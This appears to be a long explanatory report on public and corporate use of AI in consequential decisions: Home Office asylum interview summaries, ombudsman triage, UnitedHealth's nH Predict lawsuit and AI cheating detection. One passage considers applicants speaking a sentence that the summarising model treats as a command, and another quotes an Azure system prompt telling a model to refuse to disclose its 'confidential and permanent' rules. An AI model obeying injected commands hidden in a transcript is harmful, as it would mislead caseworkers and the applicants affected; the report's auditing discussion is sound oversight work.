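A small number of mistakes would cancel the financial benefit. The barristers cite a report in The Times that each asylum appeal costs around £4,000. If a caseworker's time costs £30 an hour (an invented figure), the 23 minutes saved per case are worth £11.50. One extra appeal in about every 350 cases would then cancel that saving. The Home Office said it needed a larger sample to judge value for money.

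### Checks after the rollout

All caseworkers got the policy search tool in July 2025, and the interview summaries followed on 27 April 2026. The specialists then stopped checking every summary. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which Open Rights Group published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation, found that they checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot.

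According to Illingworth, 45 of the 203 summaries that the Home Office checked failed, or 22%. If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate probably lies between 17% and 28%, well above the pilot's 9%. But the Home Office has not published its marking form, so "failed" might include minor slips as well as a missing account of torture, and the specialists in 2024 may have marked more leniently.

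The 203 and the 0.3% may also refer to different samples. If they refer to the same one, the tool produced about 68,000 summaries in roughly three months, more than the 62,171 cases waiting for a first decision in September 2025. That could still be possible if the tool produced several summaries for some cases, or if the figures cover different periods.

Even so, the change from the pilot is large. At the pilot's error rate, specialists would have stopped 90 bad summaries in every 1,000 before a caseworker saw them. At the rates found in 2026, the tool produces about 220 bad summaries in every 1,000, and specialists check three of those 1,000. Caseworkers have to catch nearly all the bad ones themselves, using summaries that, at least in the pilot, had no references to the transcript. A newer model would probably make fewer outright errors than GPT-4o, but it would still have to leave out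 most of a long interview.

The minister responsible, Alex Norris, answered a series of written questions from MPs that spring. When asked about error rates on 10 April, he gave the 2024 pilot figures (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Another MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. He mentioned a dedicated inbox for reporting errors in the policy search tool. For the interview tool, which had just gone live, he said that similar arrangements were "being set out".

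The evaluation had recommended fixing any limitations before a full rollout and then monitoring accuracy continuously. Checking a 0.3% sample is a form of monitoring, and it can estimate the overall error rate if staff draw the sample at random, but it doesn't protect applicants in the other 99.7% of cases.

### The legal opinion and the ministers' replies

Open Rights Group published the barristers' opinion in March 2026. The barristers' objections concern what the caseworker might miss and what the applicant can't correct. They accept in a footnote that caseworkers don't appear to be delegating decisions to AI, and they think AI can lawfully assist if there are proper safeguards and a human really decides.

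On the first point, they argue that a decision is likely to be unlawful if the caseworker relied on a summary that left out something material and did not fully examine the transcript. The caseworker has to consider the missing passage personally, even if the AI system processed it. They found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to read everything.

Norris's answer about reading all the evidence partly fills the gap they found. But Alsherif and Deen note that caseworkers don't have to check the summary against the transcript, so the quality of the checking depends on each individual. A caseworker could read all 50 pages, as the rules require, without noticing that the summary had given him the wrong impression at the start.

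Norris also told MPs on 21 April that AI does not make decisions on asylum applications, but provides "insightful information that can further inform choices". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tools have no influence, and an inaccurate summary could misinform those choices.

The barristers' second argument is that fairness gives applicants a common law right to know that AI is involved and to receive the summary, because the consequences of a mistake are so grave. The Home Office said in reply to a freedom of information request that it would not tell applicants, because the summary is an additional aid and the caseworker must still review the full transcript. Norris added that the department has never given claimants details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this.

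The Home Office's position has some merit, because officials have always made notes on files and discussed cases with colleagues without sending each note to the applicant for comment. But a caseworker usually knows who wrote a colleague's note and can ask about it. The interview summary also restates the applicant's own words, so she is better placed than anyone to correct it. She can already get the transcript, and the Home Office could send her the summary with it. This would add some days to each case. Many applicants would need a lawyer or translator to check an English text, so some would benefit much more than others.

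Applicants may already be able to request their summaries under data protection law, though this right is of little use to those who don't know that a summary exists. The law's immigration exemption covers only cases where disclosure would be likely to prejudice immigration control, and the barristers can't see how it would apply here.

Their opinion is advice to a campaigning organisation, not a court ruling, and they worked from limited public information. The Home Office is responsible for some of the gaps. It says it has assessed the tools' effects on equality, but it has not published the assessments or entered the tools in the government's public register of algorithms. According to Alsherif and Deen, the department told MPs in April that it had not followed the principles in the government's AI Playbook, and pointed to the pilots to explain why. The Playbook came out in February 2025,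 after the pilots but before either rollout.

A freedom of information request about the evaluation of the pilots was also unsuccessful. In the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) decision *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Commissioner ruled on 8 June that the department could withhold the information on the grounds that it concerned the development of government policy and that someone had supplied it in confidence. The ruling concerned public access and did not settle what an applicant is entitled to know about her own case.

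An independent inspection could avoid this problem, because an inspector can examine files without publishing them. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration has asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspectorate would not confirm which topics it is considering, but said that in 2025 it had found the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools to be "varied".

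### Emphasis and hidden instructions

Counting errors misses part of the problem because the sentence about the Iranian woman's two dates would probably pass an accuracy check. Someone has to compare summaries of nearly identical material to detect a difference in emphasis.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics used a London council's real social care notes on 617 older people. He made a second version of each record with only the person's gender changed, had several language models summarise both versions, and compared 29,616 pairs of summaries.

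Google's Gemma model showed the largest differences. Its summaries emphasized physical and mental health problems more when the person was a man, and more often played down a woman's needs. In one pair, the notes were the same except for the person's gender. Gemma described the man as an 84-year-old living alone with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, but described the woman as independent and able to maintain her personal care despite her limitations. A social worker who read only the second summary might well offer less help, even if everything in it was true.

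Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women. The choice of model can therefore affect how much help people get, and the staff who read the summaries usually don't make that choice. They also can't detect the bias, because they see only one version of each record. Rickman tested how models write summaries but not how social workers use them, and he did not test the model that the Home Office uses.

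The Home Office could use his method on its own tool. It said the 2024 pilot was too small to test fully whether outcomes varied between groups, but it could compare summaries of old transcripts with a detail changed, without needing new applicants. The detail would need to be chosen carefully, because an applicant's sex, religion or nationality is often the reason she is in danger, and changing it could turn a credible claim into nonsense. Age, occupation or home town would often be easier to change.

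The instructions given to the model also affect what a summary emphasises. "Summarise the basis of this claim" and "list any inconsistencies in the applicant's account" would produce very different half-page summaries of the Iranian woman's interview. The Home Office has refused to publish its instructions, citing cyber security and the risk of abuse. Illingworth wrote his own version and ran it a hundred times to see how the summaries varied, but outsiders can't know how closely his instructions resemble the real ones.

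The worry about abuse has some basis, because advisers might coach applicants to tailor their answers to the model's instructions, or to say a sentence that the model would treat as a command. But an applicant would have to say that sentence to an official, often through an interpreter, and it would stand out in the transcript. If the risk is still too great, the Home Office could show the instructions to the inspector in confidence.

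Experiments in *Position is Power* give another reason for human review. They tested six commercial models using descriptions of 50 social groups, placing the same information about a person's group either in the system prompt or in the user's message. In one experiment, the models described different groups of people. In the other, they ranked groups for resources in 40 scenarios.

All six models produced more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was bigger in larger models. In the second experiment, putting the information in the system prompt rather than the user's message could also move the rankings further from the models' usual order. These results suggest that it could matter whether a fact such as "the applicant is from Eritrea" is in the standing instructions or only in the transcript. However, the experiments did not involve summaries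 of long documents, and there is no evidence that the Home Office's instructions mention nationality.

Asking the model for its instructions is not a reliable way to learn them. The researchers quote a system prompt that Microsoft suggests to customers of its Azure OpenAI service, which tells the model to decline such requests because its rules are "confidential and permanent". They recommend that auditors examine system prompts directly. For the asylum tool, auditors would need the cooperation of the Home Office and perhaps its contractor, and OpenAI or Microsoft may have added instructions that neither the Home Office nor the contractor can see.

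### Two ombudsmen that disclose their use

Public bodies can be more open than this about AI summaries. Ombudsmen investigate complaints about government agencies and public services. Like asylum caseworkers, they have to read long and sometimes confused accounts by people who believe the state has wronged them.

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about federal agencies, uses AI to write short summaries of complaints, according to the *AI Transparency Statement* on its website. Staff use the summaries to find the right team and identify the most urgent cases, but never to decide what action to take. They also may not use AI to write text for letters to complainants.

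The UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman handles complaints about government departments and the National Health Service in England. Under its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026), complainants have the right to know when AI has been used, what role it played and how far a human oversaw it. The policy dates from February 2026 and doesn't show how well staff keep these commitments.

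| | Home Office | Commonwealth Ombudsman | PHSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI may do | Summarise interviews for the caseworker who decides | Summarise complaints so that staff can allocate and prioritise them | Summarise, retrieve evidence and recommend, and possibly decide at triage |
| What the person learns | Nothing about the tools | What a general statement on the website says | Whether staff used AI, what it did and how far a human oversaw it |
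| Who should catch a bad summary | The caseworker, by reading all the evidence | The officer who later handles the complaint | Trained staff, before the summary enters formal casework |

The two ombudsmen differ over records. PHSO requires staff to log all prompts, inputs and outputs and to keep them for a set period. Its examples of incidents that staff must report include an unchecked, inaccurate summary that affected a complainant. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, in its internal policy *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), treats most AI summaries as temporary working material that it does not normally have to keep. This is convenient and limits how much sensitive information the office stores, but a complainant who later asks why his case waited so long may find that the summary no longer exists.

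The Australian policy is stricter in other ways. An officer who decides a complaint must personally consider each side's arguments, and should not ask AI to recommend a decision. The policy also ranks ways of controlling risk. Changing the process so that the problem can't arise comes first, followed by technical barriers, technical monitoring and training. Directions to staff come last, because they leave responsibility with individuals.

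The Home Office's main safeguard, telling caseworkers to read all the evidence, would be at the bottom of that list. A tool that links every sentence of a summary to its source passage would be higher up. So would withholding the summary until the caseworker has finished the transcript, although that would eliminate most of the time savings.

### Whether triage is a decision

Triage means sorting cases by urgency or type before anyone deals with them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman bans AI from making discretionary decisions under its legislation, but says that internal sorting is unlikely to count as one if it does not "change the outcome of the matter for affected stakeholders". In law this is a reasonable position. Australia's High Court held in *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990) that a reviewable decision is generally one that settles a matter, and placing a complaint in a queue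 settles nothing. (The EU's highest court has had to consider a similar question about credit scores.)

The condition about outcomes is the difficult one. In another invented case, a man writes four pages to an ombudsman about an agency that has stopped his disability payment. On the third page he mentions that his landlord will evict him on the 20th. The AI summary reads, "Complainant disputes the cancellation of a payment and is dissatisfied with the agency's delays." Staff put the complaint in the ordinary queue. Five weeks later an officer reads all four pages and considers every argument herself. She sees the eviction date and gets the agency to restore the payment, but the man has already lost his flat.

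The sorting matters more when the backlog is longer. Suppose an office receives 100 complaints a week and can handle 90. Staff mark 20 as urgent, and the office handles those within days, which leaves time for 70 of the other 80. The ordinary queue grows by ten a week. After a year, 520 complaints are waiting, and a new ordinary complaint takes more than seven weeks to reach an officer. If the office could handle all 100 within the week, the same mistake in the summary would delay the man's complaint by a few days at most, and the triage would be much less of a decision even though the AI system was the same.

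Sorting matters even more where it can end a case. An ombudsman may close a complaint early because, for example, it arrived too late or the person has not yet complained to the organisation itself. PHSO promises that AI will not decide complaints that have passed through triage, but this does not cover complaints that end there. Its policy expressly allows for automated decisions at triage. PHSO does call them decisions, accepts legal responsibility for them and says that staff will review them. That is more candid than calling the sorting administrative, though the policy gives AI more power than the Australian office does.

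In *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, Melt Strydom (2026), who advises employers in New Zealand, criticises a company that presents its intake assistant as administrative. The assistant applies a law firm's criteria for accepting clients but supposedly does not decide whether anyone has a case. Strydom imagines a caller whose employer dismissed her 80 days ago. New Zealand law gives employees 90 days to raise most grievances. The assistant classifies her as "not a fit", no lawyer hears about her, and the time limit expires ten days later.

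His example is stronger than the ombudsman's, because the caller is turned away while the man with the eviction date is only delayed. But neither gets timely attention from someone who could help, and the delay is what harms them both. It seems better to judge triage by its consequences than by its name. If people with similar cases get different results because a summary sorted them differently, the sorting was a decision, even if it isn't legally classified as one.

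A language model still has advantages over a clerk who skims each letter for two minutes. It processes all four pages every time and may well pick up an eviction date that a tired clerk would miss. Handling complaints in order of arrival would also be worse for the man, since his would wait behind every earlier one. The risk comes from treating the sorting as mere administration, which gives nobody a reason to check it.

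Checking it would not take long. Strydom suggests auditing a sample weighted towards rejected cases, since a lawyer will see the accepted ones anyway. Each year, an ombudsman's staff could read 200 complaints from the ordinary queue in full, without the summaries. Suppose they found that six, or 3%, should have been marked urgent. In the office that marks 80 complaints a week as ordinary, that rate would mean about 125 mistakes a year. Staff could learn whether the summaries caused the mistakes only if they had kept the summaries.

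The office could also send each complainant the summary when it acknowledges the complaint and ask whether anything urgent is missing. The man could then reply in one line that he is about to lose his home.

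## UnitedHealth's length-of-stay predictions and the end of nursing home cover

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed with the decision and paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, recounts the case in a newsletter, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

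Lokken's estate sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, and the families of other patients are suing with it. They allege that a program called nH Predict, rather than a doctor, determined when UnitedHealthcare would stop paying. The company says that doctors made every such decision. No court has yet decided who is right in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*.

Workday and its customers are separate companies, so each can say the other made the decision. UnitedHealth Group owns the insurer, the software and the firm that employs the reviewers, so it has no outside provider to blame. But many people still share the work. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) on what evidence the company must hand over, UnitedHealth said thousands of employees had taken part in decisions to end patients' cover.

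### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. People who choose Medicare Advantage get their benefits from a private insurer under contract with the federal agency that runs Medicare. The agency pays the insurer mostly per member rather than per treatment, so the insurer saves money when a member leaves a nursing home sooner.

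UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) points out that Congress wanted private plans to contain costs and that Medicare expects them to limit unnecessary care. Nursing homes often have the opposite incentive, since a longer stay can bring in more money, so somebody has to check whether patients still need to be there.

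Potter reports that in 2023 the insurers made nearly 50 million decisions on whether to approve care in advance, close to two per member. Traditional Medicare made about one for every hundred people it covered.

Medicare's test for nursing home cover is also narrower than many families expect, so cover can lawfully end while a patient is still far from well. The patient must need daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, in practice, only an inpatient facility can provide. A woman who can't yet climb her own stairs may fail this test if three physiotherapy sessions a week would be enough, or if a therapist could visit her at home.

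### From the prediction to the notice

nH Predict compares a new patient with a database that Potter puts at about six million earlier patients. It estimates how many days she will spend in the nursing home, how much ability she will regain and how much therapy and help she will need. It also estimates the risk that she will have to return to hospital, and where similar patients went when they left.

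The predictions are estimates of how long similar patients usually stay. If those patients stayed for 17 days on average, some might have left after ten days and others after thirty. The average is therefore little help in deciding whether a particular patient still needs daily therapy on day 17, which is the test Medicare uses.

The program belongs to naviHealth, which began managing nursing home stays for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019 as an outside contractor. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in May 2020, for roughly $2.5 billion according to Potter. Because naviHealth also works for other insurers, it is part of the deployer within UnitedHealth and has been a provider to competitors such as Humana.

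naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, many of them nurses or physiotherapists. Some 1,500 follow patients who are already in a nursing home, and about 460 handle requests for approval before a stay. Coordinators may approve cover, but only the roughly 122 medical directors, who are licensed physicians, may deny it. A coordinator who can't tell whether a patient still qualifies refers the case to one of these directors.

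The nursing home then gives the patient a standard notice that her cover is ending, so she hears about the decision from people who did not make it and may disagree with it. The notice doesn't include the detailed reasons, which under Medicare's rules she receives only if she appeals.

### What UnitedHealth says the tool does

UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a planning aid. If a coordinator knows early that a patient will probably go home in the third week and need help with washing, she can arrange a carer, order a shower seat or look for another place for the patient to live. Some patients get stuck in nursing homes because nobody made these arrangements in time, and a reasonable forecast would help.

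Coordinators also use the tool when deciding when to review whether a patient still qualifies. At each review, the coordinator collects records from the nursing home and either authorises a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director. The company says that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement, and that periodic reviews are in line with Medicare's requirements.

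On this account, the medical directors examine each patient's clinical information and apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. They train for eight to twelve weeks when they join. They have never relied on the tool to refuse a request for advance approval, and in May 2023 coordinators stopped using it for any part of those requests.

This account comes from sworn statements by naviHealth staff, and some of it is easy to believe. The staff are also more specific than Uber was in its defence in Amsterdam, since they say who may deny cover and what those people look at. But a rule that only doctors may deny cover does not show how carefully they decide. In a separate case that Potter mentions, patients allege that a system at Cigna, another large insurer, let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second.

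In *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, the Lokken plaintiffs' lawyers, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026), argue that UnitedHealth calls the program's length-of-stay predictions "recommendations" but does not let employees depart from them.

### The 1% target

The best-known evidence for that claim comes from STAT, a health news outlet that obtained internal naviHealth documents. As Potter summarises its reporting, naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. The plaintiffs also allege that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies this.

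One per cent of a 17-day stay is about four hours. Nobody can plan a discharge that precisely, so the target presumably applied to the average over many patients. If a coordinator has 20 patients whose predicted stays add up to 340 days, she can exceed that total by only 3.4 days. If one of them catches pneumonia and needs ten more days, she will miss the target unless her other patients' stays total about a week less than predicted. A patient's cover could then depend partly on how ill the coordinator's other patients are.

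Comparing actual stays with predicted ones can also have a more innocent purpose, such as finding avoidable delays. If patients in one town stay much longer than expected, a manager may discover that the local supplier takes a week to deliver wheelchairs. Predictions make the comparison fairer because they allow for how ill the patients were. That purpose would justify investigating long stays, but it doesn't require a 1% margin or the threat of discipline.

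If STAT's account is right, the target makes it hard to believe that coordinators simply use their clinical judgement. A coordinator's manager could raise any departure from a prediction at her next appraisal. That pressure is more immediate than the one on a radiologist who overrules an AI system and has to imagine what a jury might think.

A target also makes the tool look more accurate than it is. When staff end cover on the predicted day, the patient usually leaves soon afterwards, so the recorded length of stay is close to the prediction.

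### What the Senate figures can show

In October 2024 the majority staff of a U.S. Senate subcommittee published a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers refuse care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite its figures showing that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for such care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, also mentions that the rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

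That large increase needs an explanation, but it doesn't show that the algorithm was the cause. In July 2019 the company brought in naviHealth's coordinators, doctors, procedures and software all at once, and any of them could have raised the rate. Care after hospital also includes stays in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals. Elkins accepted the company's evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either.

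It is also unclear from the lawyers' filing whether the rate counts requests refused before a stay, cover cut off during one, or both. The dispute over review dates concerns people already in a nursing home, so a rise in refusals before a stay would be serious for patients but would provide little evidence about those dates.

A higher denial rate isn't wrong in itself, since UnitedHealthcare might have been paying for unnecessary stays before 2019. Someone would have to review the additional denials to find out whether they were justified.

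### How a review date can change the result

Suppose that everything UnitedHealth says is true and that its doctors never look at a prediction. nH Predict could still affect who loses cover.

Two invented patients, Ruth and Joan, have each broken a hip and are in the same nursing home. On day 16 they are in the same condition. Each can walk ten metres with a frame but can't manage stairs. nH Predict estimated a stay of 17 days for Ruth and 24 for Joan, so their coordinator scheduled Ruth's review for day 16 and Joan's for day 23.

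At Ruth's review, the coordinator is unsure whether she still needs therapy every day and refers the case to a medical director, who reads the records, applies Medicare's criteria and denies further cover. Nobody refers Joan's case to him. She has another week of therapy, learns to climb stairs and goes home before anyone doubts that she qualifies.

The doctor could truthfully testify that he did not rely on nH Predict, but the prediction affected which case he saw and on what day. If the two estimates had been swapped, Joan would have lost her cover and Ruth would have kept hers.

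Whether Ruth was treated unjustly depends on whether the reviewer was right. If she no longer needed daily therapy on day 16, neither did Joan, so the tool gave Joan a week of cover she didn't need, and Ruth lost nothing she was entitled to. The insurer could then fairly argue for reviewing both of them on day 16. If the reviewer was wrong, the early date exposed Ruth to a mistake that Joan avoided. The timing of reviews therefore does the most harm when cases are borderline or reviewers often make mistakes.

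The number of reviews matters for the same reason. If each review of a patient who still qualifies has a 10% chance of wrongly ending her cover, her risk over three weeks is 10% with one review and 27% with three weekly reviews (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). A tool that prompts more reviews would therefore cause more wrongful denials even if every reviewer remained as careful as before.

A target would strengthen the effect. Coordinators can approve a longer stay on their own, and medical directors see only the cases that coordinators refer. A coordinator worried about her figures might approve a doubtful case on day 12 but refer an identical one on day 17, when the predicted stay has ended. The medical directors could handle every referral conscientiously, and an audit of their decisions would not detect this difference.

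It would make more sense to audit the referrals, especially those of patients whose recovery took an unexpected turn. If a woman predicted to stay 17 days caught an infection on day 10 and her cover still ended on day 17, it would be hard to argue that the date was based on her condition. A general tendency for cover to end near the predicted date proves little by itself, because a good forecast would also be close to the date when patients stop needing care.

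UnitedHealth could also run an experiment in which coordinators set review dates for a random tenth of patients without seeing the prediction. If the tool only helps with planning, those patients should lose cover at about the same rate and after about the same number of days as the rest.

The plaintiffs have so far offered a simpler pattern. They allege that cover ended after about 19 days for Lokken, 14 for Glennette Kell, eight for Darlene Buckner and ten for Carol Clemens. Frank Perry had four admissions, which the insurer allegedly stopped paying for after about 19, 10, 12 and 14 days. Their lawyers call the stories "remarkably similar". The covered stays were all short, but their lengths are weak evidence without each patient's prediction for comparison.

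### The alleged 90% error rate

The original complaint alleged that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Social media posts in September 2026 claimed that UnitedHealth was denying care with an AI that is wrong 90% of the time, a figure Potter traces to the complaint.

Suppose there were 100,000 denials. On those figures, 200 patients appealed and 180 of them won. Nobody reviewed the other 99,800. The insurer's error rate would be 0.18% if all of those denials were correct and 99.98% if all of them were wrong. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the appeals alone can't rule out either.

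People who appeal are unlikely to be typical. They may have stronger cases than the rest, or a relative who is good at paperwork, and either would make the success rate overstate the errors among everyone else. But many patients don't appeal because they are confused, exhausted or afraid of the bill if they stay and lose, and some of them may have had excellent cases. The true error rate is probably well below 90%, though this is a guess about people nobody has studied.

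A successful appeal isn't always evidence of a mistake. The nursing home may send in records that the first reviewer did not have, or the patient may have got worse. The appeal body can also reverse a denial of cover without finding that nH Predict made a bad forecast. Testing the forecasts would require comparing predicted stays with the time patients actually needed.

Lokken's own case shows why appeal reversals are a poor measure of wrongful denials. In its answer to the lawsuit, UnitedHealth confirms that he appealed more than once and that it did not cover the care he received after the denial, so his appeals evidently failed. If only reversed denials counted as errors, the denial that led to the lawsuit would count as correct.

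The plaintiffs' later filings use a different figure, that over 80% of denied requests for advance approval were reversed on appeal. The company replies that part of the paragraph they cite appears to rest on data for all Medicare Advantage insurers. Potter gives similar market-wide figures for 2023, when insurers denied 3.2 million requests, patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. An appeal rate of 12% is much higher than 0.2%, so the two sets of figures probably describe different kinds of denial and are not safe to combine.

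None of this clears UnitedHealth. An insurer that loses four in five appeals has good reason to check a sample of the denials that nobody appealed. Independent doctors could read 300 randomly chosen files, at very little cost compared with $2.5 billion, and estimate the share of wrong denials to within about six percentage points.

### Why only the contract claims survived

The plaintiffs' claims included unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith, according to Georgetown Law, which tracks the case. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of them in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides, or "preempts", most state law on Medicare Advantage plans. To decide the dismissed claims, he would have had to consider whether patients were entitled to more care or whether the insurer had judged their needs reasonably, and federal law does not leave those questions to state law.

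Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies into contracts. Each member receives an Evidence of Coverage, which sets out the terms of the insurance and states that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions on a member's care. Tunheim held that he could compare this promise with what the company did without ruling on anyone's medical needs. In June 2025 he confirmed that the claims cover only breaches of this document.

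So the case depends on a sentence UnitedHealth wrote. If the document had said only that the company would decide claims "using appropriate methods", these patients might have had no case. The company could presumably change the wording for future members, within Medicare's rules.

The wording also gives UnitedHealth a good defence. Care coordinators are nurses and therapists, so they are arguably "clinical services staff" themselves. If a coordinator consults a prediction, thinks about the patient and refers the case to a doctor who denies it, then clinical staff and a physician made the decision, even if the prediction influenced them.

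That would change if the staff were not free to disagree with the program. A nurse who must refer every patient on the predicted day is carrying out the program's decision, even though she is licensed. The staff targets therefore matter a great deal to the plaintiffs, probably more than the quality of the predictions. The timing argument is harder to fit into the contract because a physician did decide Ruth's case, although Ruth could show that a prediction changed the result.

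The plaintiffs also rely on the Evidence of Coverage, which says that the insurer will send a written explanation if it refuses a request. UnitedHealth replies that Medicare regulates both the standard notice and the detailed explanation that follows an appeal. Patients therefore had to decide whether to appeal before seeing the detailed explanation, and if the alleged 0.2% appeal rate is right, 998 of every 1,000 never received it.

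### What the March 2026 order opened and withheld

UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence exchange to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases, and hoped to end the lawsuit at that stage. According to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the court refused in September 2025, finding that two stages would cause delay and duplicated litigation.

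By February 2026 the company had produced over 5,500 documents, but it still objected to many requests. It said some of them rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict is used to decide cover. Elkins replied that whether it is used that way is what the lawsuit is about, and that the parties can argue it later. On 9 March she ordered the company to produce much of what the plaintiffs wanted.

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What it may withhold |
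|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and who they were | The source code, data, rules and medical guidelines on which it is based |
| Staff | Appraisals, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors in this field since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
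| Oversight | The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and its members' names; government investigations of AI in these decisions | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to manage care after hospital, and on the savings expected | General figures for the companies' value, revenue and profits |
| Procedures | Policies and training for nursing home claims since January 2017 | Policies at hospitals where naviHealth does not use nH Predict; documents on compliance with accepted medical standards |

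This is more than the applicants suing Workday have obtained about Workday's bias tests, partly because UnitedHealth can't say that its customers hold the records.

Staff records could settle the most important dispute, which is whether coordinators used the tool only for planning. The company will find it hard to maintain that they did if appraisals mention how far coordinators departed from the predicted days, though the plaintiffs' theory will be much weaker if years of appraisals never mention it. Elkins allowed documents from before July 2019 so that the plaintiffs can compare incentives before and after UnitedHealthcare began using nH Predict.

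UnitedHealth's AI Review Board is its internal body for overseeing AI. The company argued that the board was irrelevant to a contract dispute, and Elkins disagreed. Such a board could be the kind of overseer that Thompson recommended, but only if it examined how managers used the predictions as well as the software itself, because a tool that passes every technical test can still do harm once someone turns its estimates into targets.

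The company had also refused to name everyone involved in issuing notices, because there were thousands of them. Elkins ordered the company to identify the coordinators and medical directors who handled the cases of a sample of 300 members of the proposed class. The plaintiffs can then ask those people how they chose review dates and what happened when they disagreed with the tool.

Her refusal to order the company to hand over the source code and data follows from Tunheim's ruling. The company promised in its contract that doctors would make the decisions. Whether it broke that promise depends on whether nH Predict replaced the doctors, not on how accurate the predictions were, so the code has little bearing on the question.

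But the plaintiffs could win or lose without anyone outside the company learning whether the tool's predictions are accurate. It might, for instance, systematically underestimate the stays of people with dementia. A researcher would need the data to find out, and preemption has removed the claims that would have made the data relevant to the case, though a regulator could still ask for the data.

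### The case in late 2026

UnitedHealth needed more than the 21 days Elkins had allowed to produce the documents. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* reports that the company blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years. The plaintiffs agreed to the delay in return for more time for their own experts. In early May, Elkins granted another short extension.

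One of the plaintiffs' theories is that all members overpaid for their plans, because they would not have paid as much had they known that nH Predict would replace the promised review. This theory suits a class action, since an expert can calculate one overpayment for everybody. In August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence known as the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't award damages that amount to revising a price filed with a regulator.

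In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs objected that the company had known about the overpayment theory for years and had waited nearly three months to raise the defence after identifying it in May. They also said they would need to find out what the company had told the authorities about its practices. Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September, after a 41-minute hearing, but has not ruled on whether it is correct.

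If the defence succeeds, the plaintiffs may have to rely on what individual patients lost, such as the bills Lokken's family paid. Those losses differ from person to person, which makes them harder to combine in one case. They could also raise the question of whether a particular patient was entitled to more days, which Tunheim said he can't decide.

In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates have probably moved. According to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) for the September hearing, Elkins gave the plaintiffs' experts another month, until 14 October, and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps. Georgetown Law's list of major filings ends with another scheduling order on 18 September. The list includes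 no ruling on class certification or on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise.

Of the eight patients whose care is at issue, only Glennette Kell and Darlene Buckner are still suing in their own names. The estates of five others are suing, including that of William Hull, whose executors replaced him as plaintiff in the summer of 2026. A family trust is suing over the care of the eighth, Carolyn Williams.

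## AI detection and cheating cases at Australian Catholic University

Universities now use AI to detect students' use of AI. In 2024 Australian Catholic University (ACU) relied on a detector made by Turnitin, an American company whose software many universities already used to find plagiarism. Some of the students it flagged had done nothing wrong and waited months for ACU to clear them. ACU licensed the detector and could not see how it calculated its scores, whereas UnitedHealth owns the tool that predicts the length of its patients' stays.

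### What the figures count

Most public information about the cases comes from Bergin's *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (2025), an investigation for the Australian broadcaster ABC. According to internal documents, Australian Catholic University (ACU) had nearly 6,000 misconduct cases across nine campuses in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated" but would not comment on how many students ACU had wrongly accused. She said ACU had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

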